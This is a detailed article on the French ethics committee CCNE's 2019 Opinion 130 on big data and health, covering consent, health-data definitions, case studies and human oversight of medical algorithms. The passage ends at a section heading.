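# CCNE Opinion 130 (2019) on big data and health

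## Origin, publication and first reception of Opinion 130

France's National Consultative Ethics Committee for life sciences and health (CCNE, after its French initials) published Opinion 130, a report on big data and health, on 29 May 2019. The committee asked what happens to consent, medical judgement and shared health insurance when algorithms process large collections of data about people. It made 12 non-binding recommendations. The French original is the CCNE's *Données massives et santé* (2019), and the official English translation is its *Big Data and Health* (2019).

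### The committee and its president

President François Mitterrand founded the CCNE in 1983, after the birth of the first French baby from in vitro fertilisation. Ministers and other institutions can send it questions, and it can also choose its own subjects. Its opinions are advisory. Jean-François Delfraissy, who was president of the CCNE when Opinion 130 came out, told deputies in 2023 that the committee decides nothing and that Parliament and the political authorities settle what the law allows (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 80*, 2023). He said that some opinions on very important subjects had gone almost unnoticed, while others, mostly on social questions such as the end of life, had quick effects. He gave examples of both but did not mention Opinion 130 among them.

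At an earlier hearing, four months before the opinion came out, Delfraissy described a body of forty members: about a third doctors and researchers, many lawyers, some philosophers, one health economist and a "very small" representation of civil society that he wanted to enlarge. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 33* (2019) also records his view that the CCNE's job is to set out the questions a subject raises, listen to the arguments on each side, and then take a position or decline to take one, not to tell people what good and evil are. Civil society gained more room only after Opinion 130, when a decree of the Premier ministre (2022), applying the bioethics law of August 2021, set out how to choose six representatives of associations as members.

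Delfraissy is a physician and immunologist who spent most of his career on HIV and ran the French AIDS research agency from 2005 to 2017. Le Quotidien du Médecin (2016), a daily paper for doctors, reported the decree appointing him, which came out on 15 December 2016. He took office as CCNE president on 4 January 2017, though some accounts date his presidency from the decree. A second decree, in early 2019, gave him two more years, and Opinion 130 dates from that term. Deputies heard him again on further renewals in March 2021 and in May 2023, the last for three years. During the Covid-19 epidemic, when he also chaired the government's scientific council, he handed the CCNE to its vice-president for six months. A press release from the CCNE (2025) still names him as president on 20 May 2025. The Élysée's *Proposition de nomination d'Hervé Chneiweiss comme président* (2026) announced on 4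 December 2026 that Emmanuel Macron intends to appoint Chneiweiss to the post, subject to votes in committees of both chambers.

### From the minister's request to the published text

When Delfraissy appeared before deputies on 6 December 2016, he included the "big data revolution" in his list of subjects for the CCNE. On 25 January 2017, Marisol Touraine, the minister for social affairs and health, asked the committee for an opinion on it. Her reason was the growth of precision medicine, which fits treatment to the individual patient's genes, environment and way of life, and the increasingly routine use of big data that comes with it. She saw major opportunities for the quality and safety of care, and asked how to inform people, how they should consent or exercise a right to object, and how to protect the data. She asked for a fair balance between benefits to patients and the community and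 the privacy of citizens.

The committee had written on computerised prescriptions and patient records in 2006, on biometrics in 2007 and on DNA sequencing in January 2016. In the 2016 text, it was already uneasy that only a handful of companies had the computing power to analyse sequencing data. It may have started on Opinion 130 before the minister wrote, since the opinion's list of working group members includes Dominique Thouvenin, who left the CCNE in December 2016.

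The CCNE then ran the Bioethics Forum (États généraux de la bioéthique), a public consultation held in the first half of 2018, ahead of the periodic revision of France's bioethics law. Delfraissy counted 65,000 proposals on the website, some 180 hearings and more than 280 regional debates, though he admitted that two or three subjects, including procreation and the end of life, had monopolised the online contributions. On digital health, participants repeatedly raised three concerns. They wanted to be told where their data went and who used them. They feared that digital tools would weaken the relationship between patient and doctor, until a machine imposed the medical decision. They also worried about what might happen to the data, particularly malicious use against vulnerable people.

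The CCNE stayed neutral in its summary of the Forum but took positions in Opinion 129, its contribution to the revision of the law, adopted after a plenary session on 18 September 2018. Members had disagreed about whether to take sides, and Delfraissy was among those who thought legislators needed direction. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, Opinion 129 recommended a middle way on digital health, with as little binding law as possible, flexible guidance under the national health authority, human supervision of digital tools in care, and a duty to tell patients beforehand when artificial intelligence is involved. In November 2018, a working group that the CCNE had commissioned, together with CERNA, a French commission on the ethics of digital research, followed with a longer report on digital technology and health. Opinion 130 examined one part of that field, the data themselves, in more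 depth.

Two rapporteurs led the drafting: Laure Coulombel, a researcher, and Pierre Delmas-Goyon, a lawyer. Delfraissy presented the result but did not sit in the working group of thirteen, so his remarks at the launch are not the committee's text. The group heard twelve experts, among them:

- specialists in genetics, computer science and applied mathematics
- two officials of the French data protection authority and the data protection officer of Inserm, the national medical research institute
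- a member of the medical information department of the Institut Curie, a cancer centre
- two people from Owkin, a medical-AI start-up, and a former legal adviser to Google France whose name the committee withheld

The list includes no representative of a patient association or an insurer. This is a gap in an opinion so concerned with patients' trust and the sharing of health costs, although the Forum had given the public a different way to be heard.

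### What the committee meant by big data

The committee acknowledged that big data has no agreed definition. It adopted a practical working definition of data so numerous, or files so large, that only algorithms and computing power can handle them. It then identified four features that, in its view, make such data a break with past medical records.

The first is scale, meaning both the amount of data and the capacity to analyse them; the committee said the world's data double every two or three years. The second is permanence. Data are not used up, so anyone who holds a copy can reuse them for another purpose. The third is how fast they spread, beyond the medical team and across borders. The fourth is that processing them generates new information, which the committee calls secondary data. Le Quotidien du Médecin, in its report of the launch, gave the example of a shopping list, which has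 little or no medical content but can point to an illness when combined with other records.

The last feature matters most in what follows. Any big archive of personal data raises familiar problems of security and secrecy. A new problem arises when an analyst can derive facts from the archive that the person never disclosed, and perhaps does not know, because nobody can list those facts when the data are collected.

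The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the CNIL and pseudonymisation come up throughout the debate. The GDPR is the European Union's law on personal data, applicable since 25 May 2018. It prohibits the processing of health data, with a series of exceptions, and requires those who process data to be able to prove that they protect them. The CNIL, the French data protection authority, enforces these rules in France. Pseudonymisation replaces a person's identity with a code, so that researchers can link one patient's records without seeing a name. The GDPR still treats such records as personal data because the person may be re-identified.

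### The starting position and the twelve recommendations

The committee began by arguing that it would be a mistake to reject digital technologies because they carry risks, since "it would be unethical not to promote their development" if they can improve everyone's health and help to rationalise costs. It repeated Opinion 129's claim that too little use of digital tools in care and research already produces unethical situations on a large scale. But it considered ignoring the harms just as wrong, and held that digital change must not weaken respect for the person, justice, relevance or benevolence, which includes the duty to do no harm.

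Few people would reject either half of that position. It is somewhat contentious, though, because it treats failing to use data as a harm in its own right, so caution always has a downside. The committee declined to rank its values and wanted them balanced anew in each setting, whether care, research or the market for wellness apps. This leaves the hard cases to whoever does the balancing.

It grouped its 12 recommendations under three aims.

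| Aim | No. | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Ensuring the person's autonomy and ability to make choices | 1 | Give everyone clear, accurate and fair information about their data, whether or not the law requires consent |
| | 2 | Check periodically that legal protections work in practice |
| | 3 | Rethink what consent is for and how to collect it |
| | 4 | Have independent bodies provide a "human guarantee" for algorithms used in care; keep research data genetically diverse |
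| | 5 | Train health professionals in digital technology and its ethics, and make data scientists aware of the ethical questions |
| | 6 | Make health and wellness websites and apps open to evaluation |
| | 7 | Preserve the direct relationship between professional and patient |
| Respecting individual freedom without compromising solidarity and the public interest | 8 | Protect equality, fairness and solidarity as medicine individualises risk |
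| | 9 | Make sure that people without digital access do not lose out in care |
| Permitting new knowledge from research for the benefit of all, without abuses | 10 | Build shared, interconnected national data platforms and invest in research |
| | 11 | Assess the relevance of research projects, keep participants informed and secure the data |
| | 12 | Make it easier to share health data for research, including data from the internet and social media, with consent |

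The table follows the French text because the English translation garbles the phrase about how to collect consent in the third recommendation. In the twelfth, it also translates *faciliter* (to make easier) as "expedite", which suggests more haste than the committee asked for.

### First reception

Delfraissy opened the launch by saying that humans must keep the upper hand in the technological revolution, "and they can". Delmas-Goyon told Le Quotidien du Médecin that nobody wanted to forgo the benefits, and that the committee's question was how to encourage them without sacrificing ethical principles. Coulombel asked what consent given in advance can mean when it is hard to understand where the data will go. She mentioned "dynamic consent", in which participants are consulted again as a project's uses of their data change. The committee thought total transparency was out of reach, and she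 said people should instead trust a third party, an identifiable authority that vouches for the information they receive, the use of the data and the promises of those who handle it.

Opinion 130 came out twenty-eight months after it was requested and days before the Senate was due to debate a health bill that included the Health Data Hub, a planned national platform for access to health data. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported in its edition for general practitioners that Delfraissy said the law would take account of the opinion, but the timing must have left little time for that.

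He also announced a separate ethics committee for digital technology. A pilot version would start by the end of the year, and the permanent body would follow in "18 to 24 months". The pilot roughly kept to this schedule, since the prime minister asked him in 2019 to set it up, but the government did not create the permanent committee until a decree of 23 May 2024. The Premier ministre's *Décret du 4 septembre 2025 portant nomination* (2025) named its members more than six years after the launch.

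Coverage of the opinion in the medical press was friendly and mostly descriptive. It focused on consent, trust, keeping humans in charge at every step and the statement that data cannot replace dialogue. The general practitioners' edition called the committee's position "not simple" and condensed the text so heavily that it presented the three headings as the "three main recommendations".

Lawyers read Opinion 130 for how it might affect companies. In *Big data in healthcare*, the law firm Allen & Overy highlighted the difficulty of obtaining valid consent when analysts keep finding new uses for data, and the risk that someone will re-identify people in supposedly anonymous files. It presented the human guarantee as a protection against hidden bias, and the call for national platforms as support for the Health Data Hub. The firm's summary omitted the threat to shared health insurance, although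 the Opinion devotes a recommendation to it.

The speech therapists' federation did notice that threat. In *Données massives et santé*, an article in the federation's magazine that October, Kerlan (2019) asked whether someone who knowingly runs a health risk should pay more for supplementary insurance. Mireille Kerlan, who handled ethics for the federation, judged the opinion very important for carers and patients. She related it to daily practice, noting that patients arrive with information of uneven quality from scientific and commercial sites, and that even an appointment booked online leaves data with a market value. She wrongly took the GDPR to guarantee free and informed consent, and to be failing to do so where others reuse data. The committee's point was that the GDPR itself accepts grounds for processing other than consent.

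The opinion itself drew little criticism. None of these readers disputed its reasoning, and no reaction from a patient association or a bioethics commentator is known. It is unclear whether digital-rights groups responded. Competition for attention may be part of the explanation, since procreation and the end of life had dominated the online side of the Forum. The opinion also supported both innovation and data protection, which may have left opponents of either with little to object to.

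## Health data and the limits of consent

### What counts as health data

French and European law protect health data more strictly than most personal data, so it matters which data the term covers. The CCNE defined "health-related data" broadly, as any data that reveal something about a person's health in one of three ways. Some data do so by nature, such as a blood test taken during care. Others do so when an analyst links them with other records and can then infer something about a person's illness or risk of illness. Others become health-related when a doctor uses them in a patient's treatment.

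CCNE Opinion 130 gives an example of how non-medical records can reveal health information when combined. A phone's location history shows repeated visits to a specialised clinic, and its owner's card payments include repeated purchases of certain products or particular choices of food. Neither the phone company nor the bank has collected anything medical, but someone with both records can work out that this person is ill and may be having treatment.

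The definition clearly covers the linked records, but until someone links them, they are ordinary commercial data. By the time they count as health-related, the private information has already been revealed. The committee admitted that the special protections in France's public health code apply only to data collected during prevention, diagnosis, care or social follow-up, which excludes the bank's and the phone company's records.

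The committee also overstated its example by writing that such records "show" a disease, when they only suggest one. The person may work at the clinic or drive a relative there, and a wrong guess can do as much damage as a right one. The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar problem in the *Lindenapotheke* case in October 2024. It held that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data even when the medicines are only probably for the customer. That supports the CCNE's broad reading, but if almost any trace of daily life can count as health data, the term no longer defines a separate class of data that a law could simply restrict.

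### Why the committee rejected ownership

One response would be to give people ownership of the data about them, to keep or sell. Some in France had argued for this because the data have economic value. The CCNE disagreed. It argued that the usual idea of property fits data badly, because anyone can copy them endlessly without taking them from the person. It also placed data between persons and things, because they circulate like other information but express someone's identity, private life and choices. The committee preferred the approach of a 2016 French law, which gives people the right to decide and control how their data are used. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, had favoured the same approach in 2014.

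The difference matters in practice because an owner can sell. CCNE wrote its 2023 follow-up, *Health Data Platforms* (Opinion 143), with CNPEN, the pilot digital ethics committee that Delfraissy had announced in 2019. The opinion points out that French law makes it a crime to sell identifying health data, even with the person's consent. Platforms may still charge for access, so there is more commerce around health data than the two committees' phrase "not a commodity" suggests.

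The CCNE departs from its own position in the English text of Opinion 130, which states that medical records have been the patient's property since a 2002 law. That law actually gave patients direct access to their records.

The committee argued that health data need protection even if copying them takes nothing away from the person, because linked records can expose political opinions, religion, sexual orientation and the people someone meets. Unlimited collection would therefore lead towards a society in which many companies and public bodies watch individuals for their own purposes.

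### The argument about consent

A right to decide about one's data seems to call for consent. The CCNE argued that consent cannot carry that weight alone, and its reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Consent protects people only if it is free and informed. They must know who may use their data, for what, and what later uses are possible.
2. Others can reuse data for purposes far from the original one, so nobody can list the purposes in advance.
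3. Analysts look for correlations without starting from a hypothesis. They do not know beforehand which data will matter or what they will find.
4. People are under pressure to accept. They know less than the company does about the technology and the value of the data, and many online services are available only to those who hand data over.
5. The processing is too complex for most people to base a choice on, even when the explanation is honest, and deep learning makes this worse.
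6. So free and informed consent to big data processing is "extremely difficult, even impossible, to achieve".

The points about reuse and unknown correlations are the strongest, because better leaflets would not fix them. The point about pressure supports a different remedy. If people agree only because a service leaves them no choice, a legislator could forbid the service to demand their agreement. This point also applies mainly to internet companies, whereas the committee's conclusion most affects medical research, where volunteers can usually refuse with little consequence. The argument as a whole shows that consent is insufficient, but not that it is unnecessary, and the committee did not claim otherwise. It still called consent a cornerstone of lawful processing, while noting that the GDPR allows reuse without fresh consent for purposes "not incompatible" with the original one.

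### Trust in place of a veto

The committee therefore endorsed shifting from advance control by the individual to later checks on those who process the data, subject to several conditions. A designated person must answer for how an organisation governs the data and make clear commitments. A supervisory authority must be able to verify those commitments, with expert help if necessary. Whoever runs the processing must understand its logic. Citizens must know what information they are owed, what the data user has promised, and who checks those promises over time.

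An obvious objection is that a person who could once refuse now receives information instead and has to trust that somebody will check. The CCNE itself had stressed that data are permanent and spread quickly, and a regulator who finds a breach cannot retrieve the copies already made.

Opinion 130 addresses the limits of consent in Recommendations 1 to 3, which cover information, legal checks and the purpose of consent. Outsiders must be able to evaluate whether people receive the information they are owed. The law should be checked periodically, partly because data that count as anonymous today may become identifiable as techniques improve. Rethinking consent should inform public debate and updates to the law. The recommendations rest on the view that the old right to refuse was already ineffective, since people who click "accept" without understanding exercise no control.

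Later checks can lead to penalties, as in January 2019, when the CNIL fined Google €50 million for unclear information and invalid consent to personalised advertising. But the committee did not answer its own question of how anyone could be sure that people had received and understood the information. It also conceded that the health system might find the work hard to take on, but did not propose who would pay for it.

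### Forms of consent and views of data

Researchers had already developed alternatives to consent for a single, specified study. The committee described four:

- **Broad consent** covers a field of possible uses. A participant agrees to let a biobank, a store of samples and data, use their data, and the biobank guarantees security and controls access.
- **Consent with options** lets people choose areas, for instance heart research but not cancer research.
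- **Dynamic consent**, which Coulombel mentioned at the launch, lets participants update their choices through a website.
- **Opt-out** allows use unless the person refuses.

These forms rest on different ideas of what data are. In the individual view, data belong to a person's private sphere, and that person decides how they are used. In the collective view, pooled data are a common asset. Its supporters argue that one person's data can reveal facts about others, so that person should not decide alone, and that protecting the whole network works better than protecting each link. Some of them appeal to a "right to science" and see consent as an excessive obstacle, while others would waive it where the benefit is likely and the risk low. In the relational view, which lies between the other two, people manage their own data as members of a community that pursues a shared project and protects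 them. The CCNE did not choose among the three views and thought all of them could help to find a balance.

### Three cases

UK Biobank holds health and genetic data on 500,000 volunteers who gave broad consent. It allowed two drug companies to sequence every volunteer's exome, the part of the genome that codes for proteins. According to the CCNE, the companies had nine months of exclusive use, after which the results went into the biobank for other researchers. UK Biobank decided not to ask participants for consent again, because they had already agreed to commercial use, but it informed all of them. By 2022 it had released exome data on about 470,000 people. Broad consent worked about as well as it can in this case, which comes closest to the relational view. Still, participants who disliked the deal could do little except withdraw from the biobank.

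The Royal Free, a London hospital trust, gave DeepMind, Google's AI company, the records of some 1.6 million patients (the CCNE wrote "nearly 1.5 million") for an app to help treat acute kidney injury. Nobody informed the patients or asked them, and the committee considered the number out of proportion to the purpose. Journalists exposed the transfer, and in July 2017 the UK's Information Commissioner ruled that the trust had broken data protection law, but did not fine it. A patient later sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of the whole group. The High Court threw out the claim in 2023, and the Court of Appeal agreed in December 2024, because the judges did not accept that every patient in the group had a viable claim. The case is discouraging for anyone relying on checks after data has been shared, because the press noticed the transfer before the regulator did and the patients received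 no compensation.

The committee wrote that 23andMe, which sells DNA tests to the public, "sold the genetic data of its five million clients" to the drug company GlaxoSmithKline. This needs correcting. In the 2018 deal, GlaxoSmithKline invested $300 million and became the exclusive partner for developing drugs from consenting customers' data. The committee itself reported 23andMe's statement that 80% of clients, or about four million, had agreed to research use. But consent to research did not protect customers when hackers obtained data on nearly seven million people in 2023, or when the company filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. After the filing, around 15% of customers asked the company to delete their data, worried about who would hold it. A non-profit led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki later bought the company for $305 million.

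### Genomic data and the right to withdraw

The committee wanted to keep express consent for genomic data, as French law generally required. A genome is unique to a person and does not change, so it identifies them for life. It can also predict disease, and it carries information about parents, siblings and children. French law made an exception to the consent requirement for some research on samples already taken for another purpose.

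The reasons for special treatment are good, but they don't fit easily with the rest of the argument. The purposes of data use change most in genomics as research advances, and the CCNE itself wondered about "the efficacy of consent as a method of protection" in that field. One person's consent also exposes information about relatives who haven't consented. Express consent at least guarantees that the person hears about the analysis beforehand, whereas the Royal Free's patients did not.

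It also gives them a chance to decide about incidental findings. An analysis done because of a patient's diabetes may also show that she carries a gene variant that raises her risk of breast cancer. The committee estimated the frequency of harmful mutations in genes where doctors can act at 1% to 3%, and expected it to rise. French good practice was to tell people about such findings when prevention or treatment exists. The committee wanted doctors and researchers to discuss the matter when they draw up the consent form, because some people prefer not to know and the news may also distress relatives. People may forget these choices. The CCNE and CNPEN cite a 2020 study of the 100,000 Genomes Project, a British sequencing programme, in which 20% of the cancer participants questioned could not remember what they had decided about secondary findings.

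The committee's most disputable proposal is that research participants should need a legitimate reason, "such as proven bad use", to have their data erased. It argued that trust should be mutual, and that participants who withdraw can weaken a study or bias its results if certain groups leave. The GDPR already restricts erasure where it would seriously impair research, but it also lets people withdraw consent at any time without giving a reason.

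The worry about bias is real, but the remedy is hard to defend because it would hold people to a consent that the committee had just described as barely informed. Proof of misuse also comes too late to help. A 23andMe customer who left in 2025 because the company was changing hands had a sensible reason to go but could not have proved misuse. The proposal is not among the 12 recommendations.

### The German alternative

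Eighteen months earlier, the German Ethics Council had also found in *Big Data and Health* (2017) that people cannot foresee the uses of their data, that almost any data may turn out to matter for health, and that ownership is a poor fit because it implies a fixed relationship and an absolute power to exclude others. It based its proposals on "data sovereignty", meaning that people responsibly shape their own informational freedom. In practice, they should be able to intervene in the flow of data about them and direct it according to their preferences.

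The CCNE focused on those who process data, while the German Ethics Council put more effort into helping individuals control their data. The Council kept opt-in as the rule for care and research, with "cascading" consent: a person can decide once, at intervals or case by case, or delegate the decision to an independent trustee. Software "data agents" would apply people's preferences. Systems that collect personal data should be able to delete them, apart from well-founded exceptions. This puts the burden of justification on the data user, whereas the CCNE's proposal on erasure put it on the person.

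The two councils are closer than this suggests. The German Ethics Council also proposed "data donation", in which people open their data to medical research without strictly limiting the purpose, after a full explanation of the consequences, including those for relatives. This is very broad consent, and the CCNE's doubts about how much people can foresee apply to it too. The German council also placed the main duty on organisations. It does take more seriously the possibility that people want a say after they first consent, though its scheme depends on tools that somebody would have to build and people would have to use.

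### What became of Recommendation 3

Recommendation 3 had asked for reflection on consent without saying where it should lead. The CCNE and CNPEN gave an answer in February 2023 in Opinion 143, which the members present adopted unanimously. It concerns health data platforms, the infrastructures that give access to health data and the means to process them. Its 21 recommendations cover topics including data quality, technical design, environmental impact, sovereignty, pricing and public participation. They also include an appeal to companies that profit from public platforms to share some of the gains voluntarily. The two committees listed Recommendations 10 to 12 of Opinion 130 as most relevant to their work. They left out Recommendation 3, but their chapter on consent directly addresses the question it raised.

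CCNE Opinion 130 finds problems with every model of consent. Specific consent defeats the purpose of a platform built for uses nobody has yet thought of. Broad consent leaves people with little control, and some social groups give it more readily than others, which can skew the data. Dynamic consent costs money, excludes people who struggle with digital tools, and tires the rest with constant requests. The Opinion also describes "meta consent", in which people choose which kinds of project need their specific consent and which can rely on broad consent.

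Recommendation 17 is a compromise: people should be able to consent to types of projects rather than to each project, and should then receive regular, transparent information about the projects and partnerships that use their data. This addresses the problem of open-ended reuse about as well as any form of consent could. How well it works depends largely on who defines the categories, since people might respond very differently to "cancer research" and "cancer research with a drug company". The two committees suggested only that patients could help to define them. They did not revive the idea of requiring a legitimate reason to withdraw.

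Opinion 143 also described how far France already relied on opt-out. People can object to research on their records in the national health data system, but not to the use of those records for state tasks such as monitoring an epidemic. Mon espace santé, the online health record, opens automatically unless the person objects. In February 2023, 98% of insured people had a profile, but users had activated only 7.92 million accounts. An opt-out default produces near-complete coverage but does not show what people who never respond think. The CCNE and CNPEN described this tension between opt-in and opt-out but did not resolve it.

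The European Union's regulation on the European Health Data Space, in force since 26 March 2025, requires hospitals and other holders of health data to make them available for reuse in areas such as research and public health, once a national body has issued a permit. The European Commission's 2022 draft gave people no right to refuse. Parliament and the member states added an opt-out, which people can use at any time without giving a reason and can later reverse. Opting out does not affect permits already issued, which largely addresses the CCNE's concern about projects losing data halfway through.

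Member states may override the opt-out for certain public-interest work by public bodies when the data are not available in time by other means. They may also add stricter safeguards for genetic data, so France can keep its special treatment of the genome. As of December 2026, the rules on reuse are due to apply from March 2029 for most data and from March 2031 for genomic data. Until then, patients in France who want to keep their records out of research depend on the right to object under existing law.

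## Human oversight of medical algorithms

The CCNE proposed a "human guarantee" (*garantie humaine*) as its remedy for errors by medical algorithms. Rules on consent and information govern how records reach an algorithm, but they do little for a patient when it gets the diagnosis wrong. The CCNE expected software to interpret scans, predict readmissions and help decide whom an emergency department treats first. It also expected mistakes, because someone might choose or label the training data badly, or apply an unsuitable method. It added that people tend to think computer models are objective and infallible, so a wrong answer may go unchallenged.

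### Two duties under one name

The phrase "human guarantee" comes from the working group behind the November 2018 report on digital technology and health, and the CCNE had already used it that September in Opinion 129. The group used it to mean regular checks, some targeted and some random, on the treatment options a decision tool proposes, and a second look by a human doctor when a patient or professional asks for one.

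Opinion 130 also uses the phrase for two different duties. One is to check the system, which according to the CCNE means making sure that:

- the training data are sound and suit the purpose
- the method fits the question
- the results hold up on an independent set of data

People must repeat these checks, because a system that keeps learning from new data may get worse.

In Opinion 130, the CCNE ruled out any automation of medical decisions. The doctor makes each decision and answers for it. An algorithm's result may support a diagnosis, but the doctor alone is responsible for telling the patient about the diagnosis and the decisions that follow.

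Checking an algorithm's performance across many patients and reviewing its result for one patient require different people with different information. A statistician with thousands of records can discover that a system misses one kind of tumour, which a doctor who sees one scan at a time usually can't. The doctor knows facts about the patient that the statistician doesn't, such as that the patient has already refused surgery twice. Both kinds of oversight put a person between the algorithm and the patient, so it is easy to see why the committee merged them.

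Recommendation 4 assigns the guarantee to "independent authorities" without naming them. That makes sense for checking the system, but not for a decision taken in a consulting room. Several bodies could do part of the checking:

- **Notified bodies** assess medical devices for the CE mark, which a device needs before sale in the European Union. They are often private companies, and the manufacturer chooses and pays them.
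- **The Haute Autorité de santé (HAS)**, the national health authority, certifies hospitals. Its latest round of certification, in force since September 2025, includes its first two criteria on AI, according to Renner, Valois and colleagues (2026), in *Accompagner le bon usage des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle en contexte de soins*, a draft guide from HAS and the CNIL.
- **The ANSM**, the medicines and health products safety agency, monitors devices once they are on sale.
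- **The CNIL** deals with data protection, not with whether a diagnosis is right.

None of them is routinely responsible for repeating all three checks in the hospital that uses the software. The Ministry of Health's national strategy on AI in health makes evaluation one of its four priorities, so the government at least recognises the need.

### What an average can hide

An example shows why the checks have to be detailed. Suppose software looks for a disease in 1,000 patients who all have it, most from group A and a few from group B.

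| | Patients | Detected | Missed | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 950 | 874 | 76 | 92% |
| Group B | 50 | 26 | 24 | 52% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 90% |

A hospital that sees only the advertised 90% detection rate has no reason to suspect that the software misses almost half the patients in group B, who make up 5% of the patients and 24% of the missed cases. In a hospital where the two groups are the same size, the software would detect only 72% of patients.

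A test on independent data might not reveal the problem. If the new patients are also 95% group A, the result will again be about 90%. Evaluators have to break the results down by group, with enough people in each. A test on 100 patients would include about five from group B, and two or three misses among five people prove very little. Evaluators also have to know who belongs to which group, which can be a legal problem because French law generally forbids processing data on ethnic origin, with exceptions.

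The CCNE reported that 79% of participants in genetic studies were of European ancestry, compared with 16% of the world's population. Researchers use such studies to build polygenic risk scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants to estimate a person's risk of a disease. The committee warned that these scores are reliable for people of European ancestry but less so for people of Asian or African ancestry, who may therefore miss out on prevention or treatment.

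The 79% figure describes who took part and doesn't measure how often a score is wrong, so it is a reason to look for failures like the one in the table but doesn't prove they occur. Under Recommendation 4, researchers should preserve genetic diversity when they select data. That should help with future tools, but a hospital that already uses an algorithm needs to see the algorithm's results for each group.

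### Mastering the algorithm's logic

One of the committee's conditions for trust was that whoever runs the processing must understand its logic. It argued that abandoning this condition would mean giving up all control over bias and all responsibility. But in the same passage it conceded that nobody can follow step by step how a deep learning system reaches its answer. Such a system learns from examples by adjusting a huge number of internal values, and even its programmers struggle to explain a given result.

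The demand is better read as meaning that those in charge should know what the system is for, what data trained it, which inputs it uses and where it is known to fail, even if they cannot retrace a single result. A hospital could reasonably require this information from a supplier. Taken literally, the demand and the admission together would keep deep learning out of medicine, which the CCNE can't have wanted, given its support for useful digital tools.

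The claim about bias goes too far. In the invented example, evaluators can find the failure by counting, without understanding how the software works, and an engineer who knew every calculation could still miss it. Medicine has long accepted this kind of evidence. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. An explanation is more useful to a doctor deciding whether to overrule a result. If the system marks the suspicious area on a scan, for example, she can check that area and decide whether she agrees. The committee called for basic research in mathematics and computing to make such explanations possible.

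Opinion 130 cited the Constitutional Council's decision of 12 June 2018 for legal support, but its two footnotes on the decision don't match. The case concerned individual decisions that public bodies take by algorithm alone. The Council accepted these on several conditions. The public body must control the algorithm and any changes to it well enough to explain to the person concerned, in detail and intelligibly, how it was applied. A system that can revise its own rules without the body's control and approval therefore cannot be the sole basis for a decision. An algorithm alone also cannot decide on the basis of sensitive data, which include health data.

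One footnote correctly limits the rule to administrative decisions. The other omits that limit, which wrongly implies that the Council banned all purely algorithmic processing of health data. The Council's decision applies, for example, when an agency refuses someone a benefit, but not when hospital software reads a scan.

### Whether doctors catch the errors

Renner and colleagues explain that France has no special liability regime for health professionals who use AI. Under the ordinary rules, professionals answer for how they use the tool and how much autonomy they give it, and they remain fully responsible for what they do with its help. Their draft also reports that 65% of the 110 public hospitals in a July 2025 survey already used AI.

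The division of labour between clinicians and software is also less clear than the CCNE suggested. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised software for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. The CCNE cited this software as an example, but said it had been approved as an aid to diagnosis. The HAS and CNIL draft lists making up for care that no professional is providing among AI's possible roles. In such a case, it is hard to say which clinician is supposed to be in control.

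A doctor overseeing an algorithm has to notice its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult a chatbot's advice. One group received sound advice, and the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Average scores for diagnostic reasoning were 84.9% with the sound advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice. The trial was small and used written cases rather than real patients, but these doctors knew more about AI than most and still missed many of the errors.

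Doctors who use AI may also lose skill. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during bowel examinations. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced and the three months after, 1,443 in all. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of patients in whom they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

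The study was observational, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload may explain part of the drop. It also doesn't show that patients did worse overall, because the AI may find more when it is switched on. But the result fits the CCNE's 2019 warning that dependence on the machine would weaken the human guarantee, and that the skill of observing the body could fade if decision aids made it seem unnecessary.

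Both studies suggest that a doctor's approval is a weak check on an algorithm, and that it may become weaker the longer she uses the system. That makes independent testing of the system more important, but the opinion did not assign this duty to anyone.

### Training, apps and time with patients

Recommendation 5, on training, includes the risk of bias among the topics health professionals should study, both as students and throughout their careers. This is sensible, but the doctors in the Pakistani trial had received training in AI, so teaching the topic may not be enough. The Polish results suggest that doctors should also practise regularly without the tool and have their performance measured when they do.

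In October 2026, more than seven years after the opinion, *IA en consultation* (2026), an article in the doctors' magazine What's Up Doc, described the doctors' professional Order, HAS, patients' representatives and medical deans as only beginning to set rules on training and responsibility.

Recommendation 6 covers health and wellness websites and apps outside the care system, where nobody had to prove that an algorithm worked. HAS had published good practice for health apps in 2016, and the CCNE wanted the CNIL to take a coordinating role. The CCNE recommended only that apps and their information be open to evaluation. It did not specify who should evaluate them or what happens if one is found to be poor.

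General-purpose chatbots have since made health advice harder to evaluate than it is on websites, because a chatbot writes a new answer for each user. According to Gènéthique's *Les dangers de l'application des conseils de l'IA en matière de santé* (2026), the ANSM warned patients in November 2026 that AI health advice can be dangerous. In a patient leaflet, HAS (2026) tells people that only a medical professional can make a diagnosis, that they should not give a chatbot their name, and that its friendly tone is a reason for caution. HAS also encourages them to tell their carers what they have looked up. This advice is useful, but users still have to evaluate the chatbot's answers themselves.

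Recommendation 7 defends the direct relationship between professional and patient. The committee feared that software would produce a result from a patient's data and from similar cases without anyone listening to the patient. It wanted technology to free up time for conversation instead. Software that writes up consultations could do that, but the recommendation does not stop a hospital or clinic chain from filling the time saved with more appointments, and those under financial pressure have a strong incentive to do so.

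A union of self-employed doctors made a similar complaint in November 2026 about what the British group Health Hero presents as the medicine of tomorrow. Gènéthique's *IA en santé* (2026) quotes the union as saying that the patient becomes "a line of code" and the doctor "a signature". The complaint closely resembles Recommendation 7, though there is no sign that the union took the idea from the CCNE. The human guarantee is also reduced to a signature if the doctor merely approves what the software proposes.

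### The 2021 law and the European AI Act

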